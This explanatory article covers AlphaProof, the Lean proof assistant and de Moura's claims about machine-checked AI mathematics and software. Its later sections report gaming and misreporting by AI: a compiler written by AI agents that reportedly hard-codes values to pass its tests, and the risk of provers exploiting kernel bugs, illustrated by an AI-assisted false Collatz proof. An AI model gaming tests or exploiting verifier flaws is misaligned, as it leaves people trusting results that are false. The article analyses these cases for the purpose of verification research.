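# AlphaProof, Lean and Leonardo de Moura's case for machine-checked proofs

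## What Lean did inside AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist, began developing Lean in 2013. He is now chief architect of the Lean FRO, a non-profit that has developed it since July 2023.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, and the four solutions together scored enough for a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), calls this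 the first medal-level performance by any AI system at the contest. AI systems, several of them working in Lean, have since gone much further.

### Formal statements, tactics and the kernel

Before Lean can work with a theorem, somebody has to rewrite the mathematician's sentence as a formal statement, in which every symbol has one exact definition. The proof follows, usually as a list of tactics, which are short commands that each advance the argument one step.

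During a proof, Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the goals still open and the facts available for each. A tactic acts on a goal and replaces it with zero or more new goals. If the goal has the form "P and Q", one tactic splits it into two goals, P and Q. If the goal is a claim about all whole numbers, the induction tactic replaces it with a base case and an induction step. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

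Lean uses these tactics to build a long, fully explicit proof in its underlying logic. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks every step of that proof against fixed rules. Tactics can be large and complicated programs, and some run searches, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a neural network wrote it.

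Most proofs rely on earlier results. Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formalised mathematics, supplies definitions and theorems to build on; Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, count more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs in it. A sample proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues illustrates how much work a library can save. The problem, from the 2020 IMO, is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. AlphaProof proved this with two tactics. One brings in a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means for four numbers, and the other automatically searches for a combination of known inequalities that implies the goal.

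Checking a proof like this is mechanical. The computer applies the rules to each step, which passes or fails, so a ten-step proof takes ten checks. Finding one is harder. If a prover considers just six tactics in every proof state, the number AlphaProof's network sampled at a time, there are about 60 million possible ten-step sequences, and most of them contain a step that fails or leads nowhere. The real number of choices is even larger, because a tactic can take almost any formula as its argument, including an intermediate claim that appears nowhere in the problem.

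### How AlphaProof trained against Lean

DeepMind planned to have a program learn to search for proofs by practice, as its earlier program AlphaZero had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. People had written very few problems in Lean for it to practise on, so the team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). This kind of AI translation is called autoformalisation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) puts the yield at about 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 for each original problem.

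Many of these translations were presumably wrong, but this hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical claim, and trying to prove or disprove it is still useful practice. The supplement lists a "disprove rate" of 50 per cent, meaning that in half of its attempts AlphaProof tried to refute the statement instead of proving it.

AlphaProof uses a language model with 3 billion parameters to propose proof steps. DeepMind trained it first on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each of which pairs a proof state with the tactic that a human author used there. Given a proof state, the network ranks tactics worth trying and estimates how much work remains.

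The search then builds a tree of proof states, with the theorem at the root. Each round goes as follows.

1. Starting from the root, the program follows branches down the tree, preferring those with good estimates but leaving some room for those it has rarely visited.
2. At the edge of the tree, the network samples candidate tactics for the state it has reached.
3. Lean runs each candidate. A tactic that produces an error drops out, and one that works adds a new proof state to the tree.
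4. The network estimates the remaining work from the new state, and the program passes this estimate back up the path to correct the earlier ones.

Unlike a chess player, who must commit to a move and face a reply, a prover has no opponent and never has to commit. Kripner and Straka explain that AlphaProof therefore runs a single search per theorem and can return to an earlier state to sample more tactics there. When a tactic splits one goal into two, both need proofs, and AlphaProof works first on the one that looks harder.

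Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, and where a proof splits, only the longest branch counts. A goal that a tactic closes has value −1. If a tactic instead leaves subgoals with values V₁, …, Vₖ, the original goal has value −1 + min(V₁, …, Vₖ). So a proof whose first tactic splits the goal into branches of three and five tactics scores −6, although it contains nine tactics. The rule favours short proofs and proofs that break a problem into independent pieces.

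A scheduling program decided which of the 80 million statements to attempt next. According to the supplement, it gave a weight of 1 to statements that AlphaProof proved on some attempts but not others, 0.1 to those it had repeatedly failed to settle, 0.001 to those it proved reliably, and zero to those it had disproved. Each failure multiplied the size of the statement's next search by 1.17, from 250 rounds up to a ceiling of 16,000, which took about 27 failures to reach. The network kept learning from AlphaProof's own successful proofs and disproofs, which were stored as up to 60 million state-and-tactic pairs, two hundred times the number of examples from Mathlib.

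### Environment, reward and final check

Lean did three jobs in this arrangement, and later arguments about AlphaProof tend to run them together.

Lean was AlphaProof's training environment. Each time the network proposed a tactic, Lean executed it and returned either the new proof state or an error, so the network never had to predict what a step would do. Many other provers work without this step-by-step feedback. Kripner and Straka describe systems in which a language model writes a whole proof as text before submitting it to Lean, and some of these now score very highly on standard tests.

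Lean also provided the reward. AlphaProof learned from an attempt only if Lean had verified a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians could not have marked attempts on 80 million statements, and a language model would have made mistakes in marking them. Such mistakes do more harm than random noise, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, including tricks that fool the marker.

Lean also did the final check on the proofs that DeepMind published. This check can be separate from Lean's other two jobs, even within a single project. When Kripner and Straka rebuilt an AlphaProof-style prover from open components, they found that the tool their program used to control Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They now export every proof as ordinary Lean code and verify it again from scratch.

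AlphaProof's reward depended only on a proof's correctness and length, and this affected how its proofs were written. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result on the Lean community's chat server on behalf of the AlphaProof team, and users there immediately examined the code. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, called the proofs incredibly ugly. The solution to Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, proves the result entirely in the base case, and then completes a trivial induction step. Lean's kernel accepts the proof regardless. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the strange syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. Human experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published files.

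### Training on a single problem

General training was not enough for the hardest problems. For each of these, DeepMind restarted the training loop during the contest on that problem and variations of it, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model generates simpler cases, generalisations and analogues of the problem, millions of them according to their paper, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these along with the original. Learning from the variants updates the network, which then tries the original problem again.

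The supplement gives solve rates on Google's formal-imo benchmark, a collection of past IMO problems written in Lean. A TPU-day is one day of computation on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
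| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Training on variants is associated with a clear gain in algebra and number theory. However, the smallest budget with variants is a hundred times the largest budget without them, so the larger budget may explain some of the gain. Combinatorics stayed hard at every budget.

### The score

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6, both algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest that year, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a deduction engine built for geometry and does not use Lean, solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. Chen and Jiang say a separate system handled geometry because Mathlib had too little olympiad-style plane geometry for AlphaProof to work with.

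AlphaProof did not solve Problems 3 and 5, the two in combinatorics. Both can be stated and proved in Lean, since Joseph Myers, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, completed formal solutions by December 2024. His solution to Problem 5 was longer than any earlier IMO solution in the two main public collections, and his solution to Problem 3 was longer still. The failure was therefore in AlphaProof's search rather than in Lean, and the length of the proofs probably contributed.

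Each problem is worth seven points. The four solved problems earned full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, the top of the silver range. Gold began at 29, and 58 contestants reached it. Human competitors can often earn a point or two for partial progress on a problem they can't solve, and one such point would have been enough for gold. Two graders applied the contest's own marking rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, and Myers, who had won two IMO golds and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

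DeepMind's systems had more time than the contestants, who work in two sessions of 4.5 hours, or nine hours in all. The systems finished one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, which is eight times as long as a contestant has for the whole paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, replied to Wieser's announcement three minutes after it appeared. He asked whether one could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem, and said that the students would also have solved far more with three days each. Five minutes later he added his congratulations and said that the result was far ahead of anything before it. His complaint about the medal is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

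People also translated the six problems into formal language by hand before the systems started, although DeepMind had a translation model that had just produced tens of millions of formal statements. They did so because a wrong translation wastes only a little computing time in training but in the contest would lead to a valid proof of some other theorem. Experts also had to translate the proofs back into ordinary mathematics, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted a year later when it reported a gold-medal score from a Gemini model that worked in natural language throughout.

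### Problem 1 in words and in Lean

Problem 1 on the contest paper, IMO (2024), asks for every real number α such that, for each positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to the nearest integer, so ⌊2.9⌋ is 2.

The answer is the even integers. If α = 2k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = k·n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Adding an even integer to α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so to show that nothing else works, it is enough to consider −1 < α ≤ 1.

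- For α = 1, taking n = 2 gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd.
- For 0 < α < 1, take the first n with nα ≥ 1. Every earlier term is 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, while n is at least 2.
- For −1 < α < 0, take the first n with nα < −1. Every earlier term is −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), which n does not divide.

That leaves α = 0, which is even.

AlphaProof received the question in Lean with a blank where the answer belongs. To fill such blanks, according to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, with the help of Python. AlphaProof then set about proving or disproving the candidates. The correct answer was among them for every problem that called for one, including Problem 5, where AlphaProof never found the proof. With the blank filled, the formal statement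 of Problem 1 looks like this, apart from small details of notation:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
  {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ j in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊j * α⌋}
  = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The left side of the equation is the set the problem asks for, the set of real numbers α such that, for every natural number n greater than 0, n divides the sum of ⌊j·α⌋ for j from 1 to n. The right side is the answer, the set of real numbers that equal some even integer k. A proof that the two sets are equal has to show that every even integer meets the divisibility condition and that no other real number does.

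When the kernel accepts a proof of this theorem, the equation follows from Lean's axioms, with every symbol defined as in Mathlib. Unless the kernel itself has an error, the argument has no gaps, however ugly the code. Carles Sierra of the Spanish National Research Council points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) that this guarantee is relative to the axioms. If they contradicted one another, Lean would accept proofs of false statements, though mathematicians do not worry much about that. The kernel also has no access to the English question, so it cannot check whether the three lines of Lean express it.

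It also cannot check whether the right-hand side counts as an answer. AaronHu (2024), in *The set of all even numbers*, asked on the chat server whether a person or the AI had supplied the even integers, and Wieser said the AI had. Mario Carneiro, another Lean expert, then asked what would stop a system from copying the left-hand side into the blank. The theorem would then state that a set equals itself, and the kernel would accept a one-word proof. Wieser replied by asking what stops a human contestant from doing the same. A marker would give the contestant no points for it, and Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, accordingly requires that a person inspect the answer to any problem of this kind.

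## What de Moura says these results show about Lean

De Moura argued for machine-checked AI mathematics before AlphaProof existed. In slides from 2023, *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, he warned that large language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods confidently. He also described a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where people have to take results on faith or authority. He argued that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof if a machine can check it. He listed autoformalisation and AI assistants that write checkable proofs among the opportunities for Lean.

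De Moura's Lean FRO colleague Kim Morrison suggested an early use in research in the chat thread where Wieser announced AlphaProof's result in July 2024. Morrison said that a mathematician who suspects a small lemma is true could ask such a system to prove it, and that a bare "yes" would help even if nobody could follow the proof. De Moura did not post in the thread.

In *Verified Collaboration* (May 2025), de Moura returned to the trust bottleneck and called machine-checkable proofs "the antidote to hallucinations". He asked his audience to imagine checking by hand an AI-written proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is more than 200 pages long. He named LeanDojo, an open-source project from Caltech, and assistants from OpenAI and Meta as examples of AI for Lean.

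By 2026 AlphaProof had become one of de Moura's regular examples. It comes first in the list of AI systems in his February essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, and appears in his April and May slides. Later that year, in The Peterman Pod's interview *Creator of Lean*, he called the silver medal "a big surprise".

De Moura has a stake in Lean's success. He created Lean, and the Lean FRO is funded by donations and has to support itself by August 2028. He also works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) introduced him in October as a vice president there. When The Peterman Pod's host asked him to compare Lean with its competitors, de Moura began by calling himself "completely biased". In the February essay, he wrote that the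 mission will still have succeeded if something better than Lean emerges.

### Adoption, working environment and trust

People who cite AlphaProof as validation of Lean can mean that AI developers have chosen Lean, that Lean is a good environment for AI systems, or that a Lean check makes an AI system's proof trustworthy. De Moura argues for all three claims, often on neighbouring slides, but AlphaProof's result supports some much more strongly than others.

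As evidence of Lean's adoption, de Moura's February essay lists AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle, ByteDance's Seed Prover and systems from Axiom, Logical Intelligence and Mistral, all built on Lean. He also quotes the citation for a 2025 software award, in which ACM SIGPLAN, a professional body for programming-language research, called Lean the "de facto choice" for AI mathematics.

De Moura's argument about the working environment comes partly from his experience with Z3, a program he started at Microsoft Research about twenty years ago. Z3 automatically decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. It was good at finding bugs in software but much worse at proving that there were none. Users told him they knew the proof and couldn't understand why Z3 didn't find it, and they had almost no way to steer it. He started Lean to fill that gap, and its tactics give users that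 control. He argues in the essay that an AI system benefits in the same way, because a solver that only returns pass or fail gives the AI "nothing to learn from".

AlphaProof is good evidence for this, since it learned by proposing tactics and seeing what Lean returned. In a testimonial on Lean's website, Google DeepMind also credits Lean's "extensibility and verification capabilities" as key to developing AlphaProof. The site promotes Lean, but DeepMind was in a position to know. DeepMind did not publish results for the same system trained in Rocq or Isabelle, two older proof assistants, so AlphaProof shows that Lean was good enough, but not whether it was better. Step-by-step feedback is also not essential, since some strong later provers work without it.

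De Moura's other point about the environment is the importance of its library, Mathlib. In the Peterman interview he explains that people can't state an Olympiad problem in Lean until someone has defined the real numbers and whatever else the problem mentions. The 2024 contest supports him indirectly, since Mathlib had limited coverage of geometry, and geometry was the one subject DeepMind gave to a different system. De Moura also stresses Mathlib's value as training data, but most of AlphaProof's training examples came from its own proofs.

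AlphaProof's result has least to do with trust, because correct proofs are little evidence that Lean's kernel would have rejected a false one. Human graders gave all three of AlphaProof's solutions full marks, so they agreed with the kernel each time. That is reassuring, but it is a very small test.

De Moura's boldest wording on trust, "Lean automates the validation," is in *Lean* (2026), his slides for a workshop on 10 April 2026. He puts it directly beneath a remark by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who uses Lean. But Tao was talking about strategies and conjectures, and complained that only experts and time can show whether one is plausible. Lean doesn't help much with that, because it can check a proof of a conjecture but can't show whether an unproved one is promising. De Moura is more careful in his next lines, where he says that somebody still has to read the formal statement and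 confirm that it is what they meant.

### Did every medal-level system use Lean?

In the February essay, de Moura wrote that every major AI reasoning system that had performed at medal level at the IMO had used Lean, and that none had used a competing platform. This was wrong when he published it.

Seven months earlier, at the 2025 Olympiad, two systems had reached gold-medal scores without Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes both. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Former IMO medallists, not the IMO itself, graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score, 35 out of 42, and its result was officially certified.

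OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to invite OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean". Google DeepMind's case is more awkward for de Moura because it had built AlphaProof. In its 2025 announcement, the company counted working without Lean as progress because Gemini read the official problems directly and finished within the contest's time limit.

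Even the 2024 medal fits the claim only in part, because seven of the 28 points came from AlphaGeometry 2, which works without Lean.

Two systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover, produced medal-level work in Lean on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reported that Harmonic, a start-up, posted formal proofs of five of the six problems, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached silver level by solving four. At the 2026 Olympiad, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. It is unclear whether either used Lean, but Xiaohongshu referred to the IMO's "official judging process", which suggests written solutions for human markers.

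| Olympiad | System | Result | Proofs written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points, silver level | Lean, plus a separate geometry system |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 points, gold level | ordinary language |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points, gold level | ordinary language |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | five of six problems, gold level | Lean |
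| 2025 | Seed Prover (ByteDance) | four of six problems, silver level | Lean |
| 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models | full marks | unclear |

De Moura soon narrowed the claim. The April slides keep a sweeping heading, "Every AI System Used Lean", but the sentence under it covers only systems that solved IMO problems "with formal proofs". That is correct except for AlphaGeometry 2, which solved an IMO problem in its own formal language. His slides from 1 May, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), avoid this problem too: "Every medal-level IMO AI with formal proofs uses Lean." He repeated this claim on 12 May in another set of slides, *Lean* (2026). It holds for the three systems he lists under it, which are AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed Prover.

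The narrower sentence supports only the conclusion that teams that wanted machine-checked Olympiad proofs picked Lean over its rivals. A team that only wanted a gold-medal score could do without a proof assistant. The choices were also less independent than the phrase "three independent teams" in the April slides suggests. If the IMO's formal contest in 2025 was a Lean contest, as Brown's account implies, anyone who wanted to enter it had to use Lean. De Moura also describes a feedback loop in which better automation leads to better AI, more users and larger libraries. A proof assistant that got ahead in this way would probably stay ahead even if a rival were just as well designed.

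Lean systems have kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports results for the 2025 Putnam, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Seed-Prover 1.5, a later version of ByteDance's system, solved 11 of the 12 problems. Axiom's prover and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

### From contests to open problems

De Moura has better evidence for his claim about trust in research mathematics, where there is no answer key or panel of markers.

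De Moura opens his 2026 talks with a problem for which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had offered a $1,000 prize. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved it and had ChatGPT write the proof in Lean. On the April slide, he says that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without a verifier.

AI developers now test their systems on the hundreds of open problems Erdős left. In January 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them, and Harmonic's Aristotle then formalised the proofs in Lean. Mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team. Lean could not have detected this, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the result is new.

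DeepMind followed in May 2026 with a much larger trial, in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a new system, AlphaProof Nexus. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, singles out the system as an important example of AI's progress in mathematics. It solved several open Erdős problems on its own. DeepMind's team also reported that the system had resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number patterns. *OEIS Open* (2026), a follow-up from August, repeats that figure but notes that DeepMind's public repository contains only 38 of the proofs.

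*OEIS Open* mainly set out to test general-purpose language models on the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent, against 9 per cent for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. Within three months, ordinary commercial models had overtaken the specialised system. On a smaller set of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, the best model resolved 44 per cent.

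AlphaProof Nexus failed on about 91 per cent of the OEIS conjectures. A checker is most useful in these cases, because it can reject failed attempts before a mathematician has to read them. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on using AI to formalise research mathematics in Lean, cites an earlier DeepMind project in which an AI agent worked through a large set of Erdős problems, reasoning in ordinary language. DeepMind's team assessed 200 candidate solutions and found only 13, or 6.5 per cent, "meaningfully correct", but people had to read the other 187 to rule them out. A Lean check would have rejected those with broken arguments, though it would have passed a sound proof that answered a misread question.

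OpenAI, which turned down the Lean contest in 2025, now publishes Lean proofs. The 2026 news list on Lean's website includes OpenAI's Lean-verified refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. It also includes Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof de Moura had used a year earlier as his example of one too long to check by hand.

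In the Peterman interview, de Moura describes how one of these formal proofs was made. OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an argument in ordinary language. Morrison then posted the result as a formalisation challenge. Within about two weeks Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, had a Lean proof of about a million lines. De Moura says this would have taken experts months by hand.

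Unlike with AlphaProof, Lean was used here only to check the finished argument, not to train the model that found it. The same is true of the January proofs that Aristotle formalised. These cases strengthen de Moura's claim that AI mathematics needs machine checking, but they weaken the idea that an AI system has to learn its mathematics inside Lean.

### From mathematics to software

De Moura's larger ambition is to verify software, which he writes "is mathematics". In his February essay, he argues that people can't review code as fast as AI can produce it. Google and Microsoft each report that AI writes 25 to 30 per cent of their new code. Testing helps, but a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and an AI system can learn to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler written by AI agents at Anthropic, which he says hard-codes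 values to get through its test suite. A proof covers every input. Because Lean is also a programming language, the code, the statement of what it should do and the proof can all sit in one file.

In the Peterman interview, de Moura says that verifying a program used to take about ten times as much work as writing it, and that every change to the code could break the proofs. That work was the obstacle to verification, and there would be much less of it if AI systems can now write and repair proofs. Engineers would still have to specify what they want, but de Moura suggests they could do this by writing a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI would then write a fast one and prove that the two always agree.

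His main evidence is an experiment that Morrison ran with zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. It had four steps.

1. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rewrote zlib's compression format from C into readable Lean code.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about the new code.
4. Claude began writing a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. This was still under way when de Moura published the essay.

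The main theorem is that decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d* for all data *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, and every compression level *l*. In other words, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Claude needed some size limit to complete the proof and chose one that worked. The limit doesn't come from zlib, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

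This is impressive for a model with no special training in theorem proving, and de Moura says that six months earlier he would have thought it impossible. His two accounts differ slightly on how much help Claude had. In the essay he describes "minimal human guidance", while in the interview he mentions "a very complicated prompt" and a week of work.

The theorem also covers less than the phrase "verified zlib" might suggest. A compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged would satisfy the same equation, since it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. The evidence that the Lean program behaves like the C library is the test suite. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence", but by his own argument tests can only give confidence. AWS has a similar gap with Cedar, whose production code is written in Rust rather than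 Lean. AWS compares that code with the Lean model by running about 100 million random tests every night.

De Moura concludes that AI capability is no longer the barrier to verified software. He says the remaining barrier is the platform, meaning how much feedback, automation and library the proof assistant offers. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one piece of software, zlib. He concedes in the same passage that zlib has an unusually clean specification and is simpler than a database or a distributed system, where many parts run at once and can fail separately.

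## Whether the checker can be trusted when AI writes the proofs

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The usual test is whether anyone can get it to accept a proof of the statement Lean calls False. A contradiction implies everything, so anyone who proves False can prove any statement and its negation.

A checker can be unsound for two reasons. Its logic may be inconsistent, so that its rules allow a proof of False even when a program applies them correctly. Or the rules may be consistent but the kernel's code may contain a mistake, such as a missing check. A flaw in the logic would affect every kernel that followed the rules, and mathematicians might have to give up results that depended on it. A mistake in the code is usually quick to fix, and proofs that don't exploit it remain valid afterward.

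### Lean's logic

Thomas Hales (2026) wrote *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* for mathematicians who know set theory but not type theory, the kind of logic that Lean uses. Hales led the project that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. He explains that both theories grew out of Russell's paradox of 1901, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Set theory's axioms rule out this set, while type theory treats its definition as a syntax error.

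Hales takes "some reassurance" from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner translated ZFC, the standard set theory, into a logic of the kind Lean uses, and translated a version of that logic back into ZFC with added inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sets too large to build from smaller ones by the usual operations. Later work by Mario Carneiro helped to establish that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

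A consistent theory can still prove something false about the whole numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) partly addresses this concern by showing that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who distrusts Lean's logic on a question about whole numbers therefore has to distrust that set theory too, and few mathematicians do. Errors in Lean's code are a more practical worry than errors in its logic.

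### De Moura's argument for trusting the code

In his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura argues from four premises that people can trust a Lean check.

1. Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever found the proof.
2. A kernel is small. Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has fewer than 5,000 lines.
3. People who write kernels separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.
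4. Some independent kernel had caught every known error.

Slides from June on the Lean website repeat the case for independent kernels. They list the official C++ kernel and three others, and point to the Lean Kernel Arena, a site where anyone can submit a new kernel.

The kernel does check every proof in the same way, but the chance that it accepts a wrong one depends partly on who or what wrote it. A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to match an obscure bug in the kernel's code, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find one. Years of honest use are therefore weak evidence that a kernel will reject wrong proofs from a program that searches for its bugs.

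A Lean file can also contain a metaprogram, such as a tactic, which is code that runs while Lean processes the file. A malicious metaprogram that runs in the same process as the kernel can interfere with the check. Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug that required this kind of access, and the Lean developers fixed it on 22 July 2026. They noted that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs that may be dishonest, they recommend a tool called comparator, which rechecks an exported copy of the proof. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator.

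In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Marc Ilunga (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits gives another reason not to rely on what appears on the screen. An error in Lean's code for handling text, outside the kernel, made Lean's usual blue check marks appear next to a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the theorem. So de Moura's premise about untrusted authors holds only when the kernel runs somewhere the author's code can't interfere with it.

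There is little sign so far that AI systems cheat in this way unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who develops Lean at the Lean FRO, calls the worry theoretical. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

In March 2026 a researcher had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hunt for soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, some in Lean's independent kernels, and none in Lean's official kernel. The researcher cautioned that this is not a fair comparison of the two systems because the Rocq hunt had received more expert guidance.

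Each independent kernel is a new program with its own mistakes. A mistake in a backup kernel does no harm while the official kernel still rejects the false proof. But it is one of the two mistakes somebody would need to get that proof past both, and the official kernel's clean result lasted about four months.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

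On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to an error in the official kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the false proof depended on two unrelated errors. The official kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's error, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. De Moura stresses that the official kernel's error was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. He is right, because a kernel that followed Lean's rules would have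 rejected the proof.

He also concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as people keep both programs up to date, because it took two errors to defeat it. This argument is more convincing for accidents than for attacks. If an honest but mistaken proof has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past each kernel, and the kernels' errors are unrelated, its chance of getting past both is one in a trillion. But an attacker can look for one error in each kernel and then write a single proof that exploits both, so the second kernel only adds the work of finding a second error. The Lean release notes for the fix acknowledge that such proofs are possible. De Moura's premise that separate kernels rarely share a mistake may well be true, but the Collatz proof got past both kernels through a different error in each.

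Kernels sometimes share mistakes. Carneiro's lean4lean, an independent kernel written in Lean, had the same error as the official kernel because he had ported that part of the official kernel's code. Carneiro is working on a proof that lean4lean follows Lean's logic, but it did not yet cover the part with the error. De Moura says trying to finish the proof would have exposed the problem.

It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two errors. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the official kernel's error had only just become available. De Moura said of such cases, "This is going to keep happening," according to a security notice from Openwall (2026).

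Some people proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could express this attack. De Moura calls the idea misguided, because an attacker has other ways to give the kernel bad input, and the kernel has to reject it wherever it comes from. This follows from his first premise, since users of a kernel that depended on well-behaved input would have to trust the author.

### The August repairs and Paulson's objection

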